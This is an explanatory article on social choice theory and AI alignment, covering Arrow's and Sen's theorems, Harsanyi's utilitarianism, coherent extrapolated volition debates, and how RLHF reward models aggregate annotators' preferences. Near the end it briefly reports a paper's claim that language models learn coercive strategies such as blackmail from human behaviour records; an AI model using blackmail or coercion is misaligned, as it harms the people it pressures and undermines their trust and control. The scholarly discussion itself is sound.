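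Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of median grading called majority judgment, insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades. Without one, voters may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that a profile of grades then contains no more information than the rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns. For example, Voter 1 could hold the same opinion of B and grade it "good" by a generous standard or "poor" by a strict one. A rule that should depend only on opinions would have to treat the two grades alike, so it could use only the rankings.

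Arrow came to accept grading as a real alternative to ranking. In a 2012 interview, he described voters who call one option very good and another bad, and said this way of voting "is not included in my theorem".

### Sen's framework for utilities

In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to numbers. Each individual i has a utility function Uᵢ, which gives every option x a number Uᵢ(x), and a rule turns each list of utility functions (U₁, …, Uₙ) into an overall ranking. Some features of the numbers may come only from the choice of scale, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Sen therefore specified which rescalings leave the information unchanged, and required the rule to give the same overall ranking before and after any such rescaling.

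The table lists five such assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with examples of rules. In the table, φ is any increasing function, a is any positive number and b is any number. A subscript i means that each individual's scale can change separately.

| Assumption | Harmless rescalings | What one can compare | A rule that meets Arrow's restated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
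| Ordinal, no comparability | φᵢ(Uᵢ) | One individual's options | None |
| Cardinal, no comparability | aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ | One individual's gains and losses | None |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(Uᵢ) | Who is worse off | Maximin: order options by the lowest utility that anyone gets |
| Cardinal, comparable units | aUᵢ + bᵢ | Different individuals' gains and losses | Add the utilities |
| Ordinal, shared zero | φᵢ(Uᵢ), with φᵢ(0) = 0 | Who is below zero | Prefer the option that puts fewer people below zero, with one person's ranking to break ties |

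The first row is Arrow's own assumption. The second is Sen's 1970 result that, with three or more options, cardinal utilities avoid the impossibility only if they are also comparable between individuals.

A cardinal scale adds something to a ranking only when it compares one difference with another, and two options have only one difference between them. Take two profiles in which each individual orders x and y the same way but with different numbers. For each individual, some stretch and shift turns the first pair of numbers into the second. For example, doubling and adding 1 turns 3 and 1 into 7 and 3. If individuals' scales are not comparable, rescaling all of each individual's scores in the first profile this way changes no information, so the overall ranking stays the same. The rescaled profile has the same numbers for x and y as the second profile, so the restated independence condition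 requires both to produce the same ranking of x and y. That ranking can therefore depend only on how individuals rank x and y. This is Arrow's original independence condition, so his theorem applies.

Adding utilities avoids this only if the units are comparable. The sum ranks x at least as high as y when

Σᵢ [Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(y)] ≥ 0.

If each Uᵢ becomes aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, the left side becomes Σᵢ aᵢ[Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(y)]. The bᵢ cancel, so the zero point of each person's scale does not matter. The aᵢ remain as weights and can reverse the result unless they are all equal, which is why halving Bob's unit made option B win in the earlier example.

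Whether anyone can compare units of utility between people is an old dispute. In the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He argues that we make such comparisons all the time, and that our frequent mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, don't make them meaningless. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art.

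Ng also defends these comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and measures happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that, with this unit, a person who notices finer differences would count as gaining more from the same rise in income.

### The robot's scores

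The criteria of a single agent can take the place of people in Sen's framework. Suppose the delivery robot's owner scores the three routes from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with higher scores for faster, cheaper and safer routes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Safety | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **16** | 15 | 14 |
| **Total with cost doubled** | 17 | **22** | 18 |
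| **Total with safety doubled** | 21 | 17 | **23** |

Each criterion ranks the routes in the same order as before, when counting criteria produced a cycle. Adding the scores always gives a transitive ranking, whatever the weights. If the scores are comparable, the rule also meets Arrow's other conditions. A route that is better on every criterion has a higher total, a change in C's scores cannot affect the order of A and B, and no criterion always overrides the others. For example, even if safety has double weight, a one-point lead on safety loses to a three-point lead on speed.

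But whether the robot chooses A, B or C depends on the weights, and a small change in them can change its choice. If speed and safety each have a weight of 1, B overtakes A once the weight on cost exceeds 7/6. If speed and cost each have a weight of 1, C overtakes A once the weight on safety exceeds 3/2. The owner now has to justify the weights instead of avoiding a cycle. Giving all three criteria a weight of 1 is not a neutral choice either, because scoring cost out of 20 would have the same effect as doubling its weight.

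The owner could also use maximin and judge each route by its lowest score. B would win with 2, against 1 for both A and C. This rule requires score levels to be comparable across criteria, so each scale's zero point can affect the result. If the owner adds 5 to every cost score, the lowest scores become 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and A wins. The same change adds 5 to every total, so it does not change the ranking by totals.

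One way to avoid choosing weights directly is to rescale each criterion so that its worst route gets 0 and its best gets 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | 1.43 | **1.56** | 1.50 |

B now wins. The rescaling still sets weights, because it makes the gap between the best and worst routes count equally on each criterion. It also makes the ranking of A and B depend on other options. If C's original speed score rises from 1 to 5, B's rescaled speed falls to 0.20 and its total to 1.20, so A moves above B. The original scores for A and B haven't changed, so this method violates even the restated independence condition.

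The same method can be used for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if welfare consists in satisfying desires, we could match people's scales at their most and least preferred options. But then someone with expensive tastes may have a claim to more resources, and someone who has learned to want very little may seem well off.

Other ways of rescaling give other weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method that learns how each stakeholder weighs the goals of a transplant policy, rescales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and then averages them across stakeholders. The paper mentions making the weights themselves add up to 1 as an alternative. Suppose one stakeholder weights two goals 3 to 4 and another cares only about the first. The average gives the first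 goal twice the weight of the second if the squares add up to 1, and two and a half times the weight if the weights themselves do.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, an overall ranking has to follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states a modern version with three assumptions:

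1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that there are positive weights wᵢ such that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of

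V(x) = Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(x),

where each Uᵢ is a utility function that represents individual i's ranking of lotteries. Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, which does not ensure that the weights are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. A coin toss decides what they get under one of two lotteries:

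| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by the third assumption they are equally good overall. If V is zero when both get coconuts, this means that

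V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry),

where Ann's fruit comes first. The overall value is therefore the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

Suppose that an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, which makes her utility for an apple 0.6. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the apple and the gamble must also be equally good overall, so V(apple, coconut) is 0.6 times V(banana, coconut). Ann's weight is V(banana, coconut), the overall value of giving her the best fruit and Bob the worst. Bob's weight is V(coconut, banana). The assumptions require both weights to be positive but don't fix their relative sizes.

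The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's original proof relied on such an assumption without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Without this assumption, the theorem still holds, but the weights may not be unique.

Ann's ranking of lotteries does not fix the unit of her utility function either. Multiplying all her utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the overall ranking the same. One can therefore always choose units that make every weight 1, but the weights are then built into the units. Greaves accepts the objection that Harsanyi's theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a guide for engineers of multi-agent systems, likewise explains that comparisons between people enter the theorem through the weights.

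*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces this freedom in choosing weights to the many valid choices of a common unit. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the amount their utility rises when they receive a little more of the unit. Suppose $10 raises Ann's utility by 1 and Bob's by 2, while an hour of free time raises hers by 3 and his by 2. Ann's weight is then twice Bob's if money is the unit, but two-thirds of Bob's if time is.

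Further assumptions can settle the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by adding axioms to Harsanyi's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then depend on well-being in the same way. But the principle makes sense only if we can already tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

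Harsanyi's theorem involves adding up utilities, which may differ from well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Utilitarians, who add up well-being, would call these outcomes equally good. For this reason, Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that utilitarianism is true. Greaves replies that before expected utility theory, "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning, so Harsanyi was free to measure it by utility.

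The second assumption is also open to dispute. Suppose only one banana is available, and it would be equally good overall to give it to Ann or to Bob. Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin for it is then no better than giving it to Ann. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees with Eckersley that an AI system should not have a complete ranking of outcomes will also reject this assumption.

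Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Sen's because it concerns only one profile. It shows what form the overall ranking must take given Ann's and Bob's current preferences, but not how their weights should change if those preferences did. A designer who wants a rule for every profile has to decide this, and Sen's result shows that the individuals' separate utility scales do not provide enough information to do so.

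### Coherent extrapolated volition

A debate about AI alignment depended on the same issue. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. If people would still disagree, the AI needs a way to combine their preferences.

#### Firing rates as a common unit

Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), argued in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that Arrow's theorem is less of a threat than it seems. The theorem assumes ordinal preferences, but he wrote that neuroscience had found the brain encodes preferences cardinally. Their natural unit is action potentials per second, the rate at which neurons fire. He concluded that an AI could therefore build a utility function that meets common-sense conditions like Arrow's.

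Muehlhauser was right that the theorem covers only rankings. But Sen showed that cardinal preferences alone do not avoid the impossibility, so Muehlhauser's argument depends on whether firing rates can serve as a common unit. In the comments, Kaj Sotala suspected that the neuroscience was oversimplified, and Scott Alexander worried that the brain signal measures "wanting" when the AI should be looking for something closer to "approving".

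Even if the measurements are accurate, they don't show that one person's unit should count as much as another's. Wei Dai replied that an agent's brain may represent its preferences by one of the infinitely many utility functions that fit its choices, but that using this one to compare people seems "morally indefensible". The commenter roystgnr imagined people who modify themselves so that all their utilities are 100 times larger. Their own choices would stay the same, but they would have 100 times as much influence on the total. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk raise a related problem for measuring well-being by firing rates. The same change in the brain would then have to be worth the same in all circumstances.

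#### Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous writer replied that cardinal preferences do not avoid the impossibility, citing a theorem from Schmeidler and Kalai's *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977). The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's result would still hold if individuals and society expressed their preferences by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, which represent preferences over gambles. Schmeidler and Kalai proved that the result does hold with an added continuity condition but fails without it.

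Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem adds a continuity condition on the aggregation rule, which requires, roughly, that small changes in people's utilities do not cause large changes in the overall result. This is different from the continuity axiom in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory, which concerns how one person ranks gambles and which everyone in the theorem already satisfies. The 2013 post treated the two as the same when it concluded that the theorem applies to any AI that models people with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Giving up the axiom therefore does not avoid the theorem in the way the post supposed.

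Two commenters, Qiaochu Yuan and Nisan, explained that the theorem treats two utility functions as the same if they differ only in unit and zero point. Adding such functions requires a standard scale, for example one that gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. The scale then depends on which options are on the list, so the sum violates the theorem's independence condition. The robot's rescaled scores also violated this condition when a change to C reversed the order of A and B.

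The commenters also doubted the theorem's definition of a small change. If all of someone's preferences weaken by the same factor, their scores on a standard scale stay the same until the person becomes completely indifferent and the scale collapses. The theorem's definition separates complete indifference from all other preferences, even very weak ones, and both commenters thought this was the wrong way to measure closeness. Continuity can also conflict with other conditions when independence is not required. Chichilnisky's *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* shows that with finitely many options, no continuous rule for such utilities both treats people equally and respects unanimity.

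In the comments on the 2013 post, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if one added people's utility functions and ignored scaling. Yuan answered that the theorem does not cover this, because the theorem assumes that only the preferences behind a utility function are meaningful, whereas Yudkowsky was treating the numbers themselves as given. The post's author accepted the correction. Another commenter, jacobt, made the suggestion more explicit by proposing that the scaling factors be chosen at the start and never changed. The robot's original scores work this way, and their totals meet the restated independence condition.

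The commenters were right that fixed utility functions fall outside the theorem, but calling preferences cardinal does not solve the problem, as the 2013 post argued. An AI that learns what people want only from their choices, including choices between gambles, cannot learn how one person's units of utility compare with another's, so someone has to supply that comparison. Yuan and another commenter, Gwern, warned that a bad choice of comparison could create a "utility monster", a person whose utilities are so large that nobody else's preferences matter. Gwern noted that people would then have an incentive to become one.

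Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which every participant has the same amount of money to spend on the outcomes they want, so that nobody can become a utility monster. If people also had to pay to prevent outcomes they dislike, removing an outcome that was not going to win could leave someone with more money to spend elsewhere and change the result. Yudkowsky thought this could be morally right, in which case violating independence would be no reason to reject the method.

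## Training one AI model on many people's preferences

Developers who train a language model on human feedback combine many people's preferences into one set of scores, usually without deliberately choosing a voting rule. They calculate the scores from comparisons in which people say only which of two responses they prefer, so the data are ordinal even though the scores look cardinal. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count does.

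### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so that responses people tend to choose get higher scores.
3. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

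The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(y) is the reward for response y, an annotator prefers y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the formula treats annotators as interchangeable. If 60% of annotators prefer y, it works as though each person chose y 60% of the time, even if 60% always prefer y and the rest never do.

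### Why the reward model ranks responses by Borda score

Take one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each reward is zero. This gives the first-order condition

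Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y, z) for every response y,

where z runs over the other responses. The right side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators, because y earns a point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. The left side is the reward model's prediction of the same total.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if y also competed against itself, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z)) sums over all the responses, including y. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results, and credit Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

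Suppose five annotators rank three responses, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third:

| | Three annotators | Two annotators | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ABC | BCA | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| After | ABC | BAC | 8 | 7 | 0 |

In the first profile, B outscores A 7 to 6, although three of the five annotators prefer A. Solving the first-order condition gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, when the actual figure is 60% in both cases. The two errors cancel because the condition only requires A's predicted shares to have the right sum.

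If the two annotators who rank the responses BCA switch to BAC, A leads by 8 to 7, though nobody has changed their view of A against B. This violates Arrow's independence. The reward model meets his other conditions:

| Condition | Does an unrestricted reward model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | Yes, if developers add a small penalty on large rewards |
| Social Ordering | Yes, because the rewards are numbers |
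| Weak Pareto | Yes, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score |
| Nondictatorship | Yes, because other annotators can outscore any one person |
| Arrow's independence | No |

The penalty matters in the second profile, where C loses every comparison and its reward would otherwise fall without limit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that rewards with this penalty still rank the responses by average win rate, so the ranking stays the same.

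Preferring B in the first profile is defensible because everyone ranks B first or second, while two annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours such compromises, and that its critics think it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

The last step of training can magnify a small lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(κr), where r is the reward and κ is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the original model gave A, B and C equally often, the trained model gives B 51% of the time when κ is 1 and 82% of the time when κ is 5.

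Some developers keep only the majority's choice, not the split between annotators, before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. A then wins in both profiles. This changes the winner but doesn't avoid the theorem, because Copeland's rule also violates Arrow's independence condition.

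### Near-duplicate responses

The ranking also depends on which responses the annotators see. If developers draw the responses at random, a response's Borda score is its chance of beating another random draw. In the first profile, B leads because everyone prefers it to C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, that preference adds too little to B's score to keep it ahead of A.

Now suppose the language model also generates three paraphrases of A, and annotators choose between versions of A at random. With six responses drawn equally often, C makes up only a sixth of the draws, so all four versions of A outrank B. The paraphrases have changed the result without adding information about what people want. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

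Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding near-duplicate responses can substantially change the rewards in standard RLHF. They propose weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. The four versions of A then share one weight. If that weight is equal to B's and C's, B leads again.

In a test on a single prompt, with language models as annotators, near-duplicate responses changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one. But to use the weighting, developers must decide when two responses are close. If their measure puts "take the medicine" near "don't take the medicine" because the words are similar, the weighting will treat opposite advice as duplicates.

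### Reversing a unanimous preference

A practical reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the responses instead of storing a separate number for each one. Changing one reward therefore changes others. This can make the model violate Weak Pareto, which it would satisfy if it could set each reward independently.

Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of features, even if each annotator's own preferences also follow a weighted sum of those features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with one annotator and three responses. Here is a version with numbers:

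| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Annotator's value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and so ranks the responses XYZ. The reward model's two weights can be any numbers whose squares add up to 1. Training puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that best separates X from Y and Z. The difference between Y and Z is so small that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the training loss, and the fitted ranking is XZY.

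This example limits the weights explicitly, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If they are split over which of two responses is better, a large gap between the two rewards fits some of their choices better and the rest worse. The best fit therefore has a moderate gap, which limits the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that more flexible reward models can fail. A polynomial reward model of any fixed degree can reverse a unanimous preference, even with only two features and three annotators. The counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. A polynomial of high enough degree could fit any one of these examples, but it would fail on a larger one. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind language models.

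Hundreds of annotators will seldom agree unanimously, but written principles can take their place. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares responses according to such principles. With only a few principles, the same response often ranks higher under all of them. Reversing that unanimous ranking when combining them could give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

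Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model satisfies unanimity if its comparison data cover all directions of difference evenly and every difference has the same length. Developers can rescale the lengths, but covering all directions may require new comparisons. Even then, the model can reverse majority preferences that form an ordering. They question whether that is a fault, since a model that always followed the majority would switch completely when support for one view rose from 49% to 51%.

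Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (October 2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much a linear model's rewards must be adjusted to respect unanimous and majority preferences. Suppose three responses differ in a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rise or fall with the feature, so it can never rank the middle response first. If the rewards equal the feature values, adding 1.001 to the middle response's reward puts it first. The researchers find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference, or, where majorities form cycles, as many of the majority preferences as their method can keep.

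The adjustments apply only to responses in the data, so developers can't use them to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also look for weights that make few mistakes on their own. They tested these weights on rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. The test combined 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in all:

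| Linear reward model | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest adjustments | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Adjustments with a penalty for mistakes | 0.44% | 1.72% |

These figures show that reversals occur with real preferences and that a different fitting method can prevent most of them. They measure mistakes on the same preferences that the two new methods used as constraints, so they don't show how well the weights rank new responses.

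### What comparisons hide about intensity

Respecting every majority preference could still leave people badly off on average. Suppose a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from B, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.11 from B. The average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.088 for B. If each user picks A over B with probability σ(5d), where d is A's utility minus B's, the first group almost always picks A and the rest pick B about 63% of the time. B then wins 51% of all comparisons, so a reward model trained on them scores B higher.

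If every user preferred B very slightly, B would also win 51% of comparisons. Developers who see only the totals cannot tell these two populations apart. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average rewards from such comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two annotators and two responses. The error can be arbitrarily large.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users pick y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), so a larger β means their choices follow their utilities more reliably. The example above has β = 5, and choosing B there gives a ratio of 0.2/0.088, or about 2.3.

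For large β, the bounds are:

| Method | Model can move freely | Model must stay near the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β, or unlimited for some ways of sampling pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

When β is 5, the exact lower limit for any method is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility if each user makes only one comparison. These are worst-case figures, and an actual population may lose much less.

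The bounds would be worse if people never made mistakes. If everyone always picked the option with higher utility, the worst-case loss would grow with the number of options, because a slight preference would produce the same answer as a strong one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose less consistently when their preference is slight, so their choices give some information about how strong it is.

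But inferring the strength of preferences from mixed answers assumes that every user makes mistakes at the same rate for the same difference in utility. If Ann answers more carefully than Bob, her preferences will look stronger than his even if they are equally strong. As in the debate about coherent extrapolated volition, someone has to decide how to compare different people's preferences, and here they do so by using the same value of β for everyone.

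Collecting more information from each annotator can help more than changing the method. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist in a population and how common each is. Developers could then choose a goal other than average utility. For example, if one response gives everyone a utility of 2 and another gives half the users 3 and the rest 1, the averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first.

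### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose responses people would prefer to any rival model's at least half the time, without turning their comparisons into a single score for each response. If there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point, the result is a maximal lottery. Developers approximate it by training the model against versions of itself.

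In the first five-annotator profile, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so Nash learning always produces A, whereas RLHF favours B. Like any maximal lottery, Nash learning chooses randomly among the responses if majorities form a cycle, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to it.

Nash learning does better under Gölz and colleagues' bounds, especially when the model has to stay near the original, as it does in practice. It still can't account for how strongly people feel when the comparisons don't reveal it. In the example where a fifth of users love A, Nash learning would give everyone B all the time, because B wins 51% of comparisons. Adding exact copies of a response does not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-duplicates can, however similar they are.

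### Limiting harm to individuals

An August 2026 proposal keeps track of who gave which answers, so that developers can see how a model affects each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A deployed model repeatedly chooses between two options. Its "impact" is the average, over all these choices, of

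(probability of the first option − ½) × (difference in features between the options).

Multiplying the impact by a person's weights gives that person's gain or loss compared with a model that picks at random. Because each person's gain is a weighted sum, developers can maximise the total gain while guaranteeing everyone a minimum gain.

For example, suppose a model must choose between two options, and that Ann gains 3 from the first option over the second while Bob loses 1. If the model always picks the first option, Ann is 1.5 better off than with a coin toss and Bob is 0.5 worse off. If nobody may be more than 0.25 worse off than with a coin toss, the model can pick the first option at most 75% of the time, which reduces the total gain from 1 to 0.5. If nobody may be worse off at all, the model has to toss a coin. With many choices, it can do better by favouring Bob on those he cares about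 more.

In the same framework, if a model trained with RLHF faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, everyone gains or loses exactly as much as if the model copied a randomly chosen annotator each time. This is consistent with the Borda result. In the first five-annotator profile, copying a random annotator would mean choosing A over B 60% of the time, while the fitted rewards imply 42%. But A's wins over B and C add up to the same total either way.

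If annotators always choose the option they prefer, and each is equally likely to judge any comparison, the result is a random dictatorship, in which each person's chance of deciding is fixed in advance. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. It is not a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, because no one person always prevails. But average utility can be arbitrarily far below the best possible when many people weakly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the opposite.

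Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated these methods using real people's choices in four areas: kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, the Moral Machine's dilemmas and language-model responses. For the language-model data, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators using 15 features. All three methods without guarantees (RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising the total) left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum protected these annotators but lowered the average, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

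In the Moral Machine and language-model data, people disagreed about which options were better, while in the kidney and food data they mostly agreed about which were better but differed in how strongly they cared. The random dictatorship did not come close to its worst case in any of the four data sets. These gains and losses depend on the estimated preferences, so harm to a person who cares about something outside the chosen features might not appear in the calculation.

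### Whether democratic alignment is impossible

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Arrow's theorem and one by Amartya Sen: "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Mishra argues that no voting rule lets developers train an AI model while treating all annotators equally. But the Borda count, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries all treat annotators equally. Arrow's theorem excludes only rules that also meet his other conditions, and an unrestricted reward model already fails one of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

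Sen's theorem concerns individual rights. It says that no rule can do all of the following:

- accept every profile;
- reject any option if everyone prefers some other option to it; and
- give at least two people the final say over a pair of options that differ only in something private to them.

Mishra illustrates it with two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (F), that it is not (N), and that its agenda is complicated (C). One annotator ranks them CFN and the other NCF. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts C above F and N above C, and that this leads to an inconsistency. It doesn't, because the model can choose N, and no other statement ranks above N for both annotators.

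If the second annotator ranked the options FNC, there would be a conflict. Giving the first annotator the final say over C and F would rule out F, and giving the second the final say over N and C would rule out C. N would be ruled out because both annotators prefer F to it, so no option would be left. But it is hard to see why either annotator should have the final say over a political statement that the model will make to everyone.

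Mishra also concludes that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorems don't imply this. They imply only that a rule must fail for some profiles. If "universal alignment" means that every user gets their favourite response from the same model, no theorem is needed to show that it is impossible when two users want opposite answers. These objections don't affect Mishra's practical recommendations that developers disclose how they combine annotators' preferences and build models for particular groups and purposes.

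Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that language models learn coercive strategies such as blackmail from records of human behaviour, that morality varies with circumstances, and that humanity has no coherent shared goal. As part of this argument, they take Arrow's theorem to show that no definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial all at once.

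This goes beyond the theorem, which does not rule out a weighted sum of comparable utilities. Sornette and colleagues themselves base a minimal morality on suffering, which they say has a shared biological basis. If we can compare one person's suffering with another's, even roughly, we have information that Arrow excluded. The theorem has no bearing on whether their claims about blackmail and about AI outpacing governments are true.

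Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, read the same theorem as advice about design. Rules that use only rankings have to weaken independence to avoid dictators and vetoes, and many usable rules do so. Developers can also collect grades, approvals or ratings instead. The difficulty is choosing between the rules, because they can disagree completely. In one of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, 23 people rank three options:

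| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking** | ABC | ACB | BCA | CAB | CBA |

The Borda count ranks the options CBA, instant runoff ranks them ABC, and a rule that drops the narrowest majority in the cycle ranks them BCA. Because the three rules produce different winners, whoever picks the rule can decide the result, which is a good reason to pick it openly and before seeing the rankings.

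Conitzer and colleagues add that developers have to decide whom to ask and what counts as an option. For instance, a language model can sometimes list several answers in a single response instead of choosing one side of a disagreement. That response may be acceptable to people who would reject each answer on its own.

### Personalised models

Developers don't always need a collective ranking. If one user wants short answers and another wants long ones, an assistant can give each what they want. Arrow's theorem doesn't limit this, because the assistant follows only one user's preference ordering at a time.

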